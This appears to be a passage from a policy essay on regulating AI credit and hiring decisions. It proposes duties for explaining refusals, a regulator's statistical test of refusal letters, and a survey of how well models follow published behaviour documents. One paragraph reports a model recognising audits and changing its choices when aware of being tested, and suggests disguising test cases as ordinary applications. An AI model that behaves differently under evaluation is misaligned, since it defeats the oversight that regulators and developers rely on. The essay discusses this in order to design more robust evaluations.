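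The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to change this division of duties. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the firms that use their systems, though those firms often have fewer resources and are not best placed to prevent harm. It recommends assigning responsibility to whoever can best prevent the harm. For explanations, that would probably mean dividing the work, because only the maker can keep old versions available and warn of changes, and only the bank knows its own instructions and pass marks.

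### Five possible duties

Existing laws mostly require no more than written reasons. The table compares that requirement with four stricter duties. Its entries are inferences from the laws and experiments described so far, not results of a trial.

| Duty | What a person could predict | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons alone | Which facts matter, but rarely which changes would be enough | Very little | Nobody checks whether the reasons mislead |
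| Written reasons, with their accuracy on altered cases measured and published | More altered cases, with a known error rate | Regular tests with readers | A good average doesn't show that one person's letter is right |
| A tool for trying altered facts | The current system's decision on any change the person enters | Many extra runs of the model, and security | People could copy or game the system |
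| A simple published rule in place of the frontier model | Every altered case, for someone who can do the sums | Possibly less accurate decisions | Some decisions don't fit a simple rule |
| Notice when the model changes, with earlier promises honoured for a period | Whether earlier advice still holds | Loans that the new model would have refused | It adds little if the original letter promised nothing |

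The tool is a version of the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. A frontier language model may give different answers to the same application, so the tool needs to run each altered case more than once. The bank could run it ten times and report, for example, that the model approved it seven times. The tool must also use everything the real decision uses, or it will have the same weakness as SCHUFA's old online simulator. Job applications are harder to test, because someone has to write "two more years of experience" into a résumé, and the wording might affect the answer as much as the experience does.

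A decision-maker can publish its rule and still use a language model. A model could read a loan applicant's payslips and bank statements and extract the income, the missed payments and the length of the credit history. The bank could then decide using only a published formula like the toy lender's. The applicant could check the three facts against their own papers and calculate the result of any change, as people can with SCHUFA's published score. The bank would lose whatever the model could infer from the rest of the file. That loss may be tolerable for a small loan, but it would be much greater for a research post, where the employer may not know what it is looking for until it has read the applications.

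A bank could honour its earlier letters by keeping the old model, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, but this is often impossible with a rented model because the maker can withdraw it. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the old version, which may be a reason to choose one. A bank that can't keep the old model has to promise approval on stated terms: "If you apply within 12 months with an income of at least 58,000 euros and your other circumstances are no worse, we will approve you."

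A bank can easily estimate the cost of such promises. Suppose it sends 10,000 of these letters a year, 500 recipients meet the condition and reapply, and a new model would refuse 50 of them. If the bank loses an average of 2,000 euros on each of those 50 loans, the promises cost 100,000 euros, or 10 euros a letter. The cost could be much higher in a recession, so a bank would want the right to stop making new promises, though not to break old ones.

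### How to measure whether the letters work

Publishing the accuracy of written reasons would combine Mayne and colleagues' test with Chan's proposal, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, that developers regularly publish how well their models follow the documents that describe their intended behaviour. Neither paper suggests testing refusal letters, so the following design is an extrapolation.

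The bank shouldn't choose the altered cases, since it could pick changes its letters cover. A regulator could run the test in four steps.

1. The regulator draws 400 refusals at random from the bank's files and collects the letters the bank sent.
2. For each refused applicant, it finds a real application that differs in one or two facts and has the bank's model decide it several times, taking the most common answer. It keeps searching until the model refuses 200 of these altered cases and approves the other 200.
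3. Five members of the public predict the decision on each altered case, first without the letter and then with it. The majority prediction counts.
4. The regulator publishes the results, separately for the two groups of 200.

Using language models to read the letters would cost less, but the earlier comparison with human readers suggests that they would be poor substitutes. The test is split evenly between refusals and approvals so that it doesn't mainly reward readers for recognising changes that don't help. Hypothetical results could look like this.

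| Altered cases | Right without the letter | Right with the letter | Corrected by the letter | Made wrong by the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 still refused | 156 | 176 | 28 | 8 |
| 200 now approved | 140 | 144 | 16 | 12 |
| All 400 | 296 | 320 | 44 | 20 |

Readers with the letter are right 80 percent of the time. The *standard error*, which measures how far such a figure typically strays by chance, is:

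√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 points

The true accuracy therefore probably lies within about two standard errors, between 76 and 84 percent. The gain of 6 points has a standard error of its own. Because the same readers predict twice, it depends only on the predictions that the letter changed:

√(44 + 20 − (44 − 20)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.02

The standard error is again 2 points, so the true gain is probably between 2 and 10 points. If the regulator had used separate groups of readers, one with letters and one without, the standard error would have been about 3 points, and the test could barely have ruled out a gain of zero.

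Detecting small gains requires much larger samples. If the letters really improved accuracy by 2 points and changed as many predictions as in the table, the regulator would need about 3,100 altered cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Showing more altered versions of each file or adding readers per case can't replace adding files, because predictions about the same file tend to be right or wrong together.

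The threshold should apply to the gain, and the gain's whole probable range should be above zero in both groups. This bank's letters pass for the cases that stay refused, where the gain is 10 points (range 4 to 16), but fail for the cases that become approvals, where it is 2 points (range −3 to 7). The bank would have to write better letters or pay for a larger test.

A regulator could also demand a minimum NSG. The bank's is 24/104, or 0.23. None of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested exceeded 0.365, so a requirement of 0.8 would effectively ban frontier models from lending unless explanations improve greatly. Legislators might want such a ban for some decisions, but they should then openly require that those decisions follow a simple rule.

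The regulator should count misleading letters separately, because helping one applicant doesn't make up for another spending a year following bad advice. Suppose that in 28 of the 400 cases, all five readers are wrong after reading the letter. That is 7 percent, a rate similar to those of the frontier models in the study by Mayne and colleagues. In 16 of the 28, most readers were already wrong before they saw the letter, so it didn't help but didn't cause the error either. In the other 12, most readers were right until the letter misled them. Publishing both numbers would show how many letters were harmful rather than just unhelpful.

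With 400 cases, a measured rate of 7 percent means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 9.5 percent, so a legal limit of 5 percent would be hard to enforce with a sample of this size. The regulator would need roughly 2,500 cases to measure the rate to within one point.

### Secrets, gaming and cost

Trade secrets are a weak objection to the measured test. The bank would publish its error rates and show the rest, including its instructions and pass marks, to the regulator in confidence. The EU's Court of Justice already expects firms to show disputed information to an authority or a court. Chan notes that developers can redact more from published documents than from those they send to a government client.

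The objection is stronger against a tool for trying altered facts. If each applicant could try 20 changes, someone with 1,000 fake accounts could run 20,000 altered cases, enough to learn a good deal about how the model treats a typical file. The bank could reduce this risk by limiting the tool to people with a verified identity and a real application on file. It could also leave out facts that are easy to fake, such as the age of a relative's credit card, and disclose that it has done so. An applicant who tries an income of 58,000 euros in the tool would still have to produce the payslips to get a loan.

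A published test gives developers a reason to train their models to pass it. This does little harm if the regulator draws new cases each time, since a model can then pass only by explaining its decisions better or by deciding more predictably. The greater danger is that a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

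An altered loan file should be harder to recognise as a test than a staged audit, because it looks like the bank's ordinary work. The regulator could send its test cases through the same channel as real applications and include some that the model has already decided. If the model decides those cases differently this time, and its version hasn't changed, the other test results deserve less trust.

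The cost of testing for each firm depends mainly on how many firms can share it. If five people read each of 400 cases, and each person reads 40 cases in an hour, the test takes 50 people one hour each, plus the regulator's work in preparing the cases. A large bank could easily afford this, but a landlord with ten flats couldn't, and would never have 400 refusals to sample. The company that sells the landlord's screening software could run one test for all its customers and pass on the results with the instructions that Article 13 requires. The results would apply only to landlords who use the standard settings, so a landlord who added their own instructions to the model would need a new test or have to rely on a published rule.

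### Behaviour documents as explanations in advance

Some makers of frontier models publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has Claude's Constitution, and Microsoft published one in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) observes that developers around the world have begun to write them with little independent guidance. These documents explain a model's behavior in advance, since someone who reads one should be able to predict what the model will do.

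Documents like the Model Spec can help people predict a model's behavior when the rules are clear. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which a developer instructs a model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. The Model Spec gives the developer's instruction priority, so a reader can predict that the model will write one. Similarly, if a bank instructs the model to refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year, a borrower who knows about the instruction can predict that a good excuse won't help. But the bank's instruction isn't in the Model Spec. Chan suggests that firms that build on a model could publish their own documents, which might be more useful than the maker's.

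OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It now organises its guidance around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent, and most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Judgment may well make the models more useful, but it is harder to predict than a rule. Worked examples could help readers, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't teach anyone what the model should do in difficult cases. The toy applicant has the same problem with letters that settle only the cases far from the decision boundary.

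A behaviour document also misleads readers if the model doesn't follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of its own. The available measurements used earlier versions of these documents.

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SpecEval* (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Claude's Constitution | Average adherence score of 84% |
| Guo and Wolfe | OpenAI models on 596 mostly everyday prompts | 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
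| Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS* | GPT-4o on the Model Spec's strict rules, including under pressure | Violations in 58 of 160 tests (36%) |
| Rhodes and Singer | Claude Haiku 4.5 on the strict rules in Claude's Constitution | No violations in 88 tests |

GPT-4o is more than a year older than the version of the Model Spec that Rhodes and Singer used, so they also tested the newer GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of questions. On these questions, GPT-5.5 violated the strict rules 32 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4o. Their method tends to drop qualifications from the rules, which inflates the number of violations.

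The results also depend heavily on the grader. When Rhodes and Singer had three models grade a sample of GPT-4o's answers, the violation rates were 22.5, 35 and 42.5 percent, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Guo and Wolfe likewise advise against taking their absolute scores too seriously. With 596 prompts, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance.

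Even careful readers disagree about what the Model Spec requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it, and any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of the responses. They disagreed, for example, about whether a response on loan-approval algorithms needed a disclaimer. If readers can't agree on whether an existing response complies, they will probably struggle to predict responses from the document.

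Readers may also have the wrong edition of the Model Spec. According to *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), the Spec and OpenAI's models change on separate schedules, and outsiders don't know which edition OpenAI used to train a given model. A borrower who read the October edition might be dealing with a model that OpenAI trained on an earlier edition.

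Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to write vaguer documents or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A bank that promised only to "consider every application carefully" could score 100 percent for adherence, but its promise would show a gain of about zero on the predictive test because it wouldn't help anyone predict a decision.
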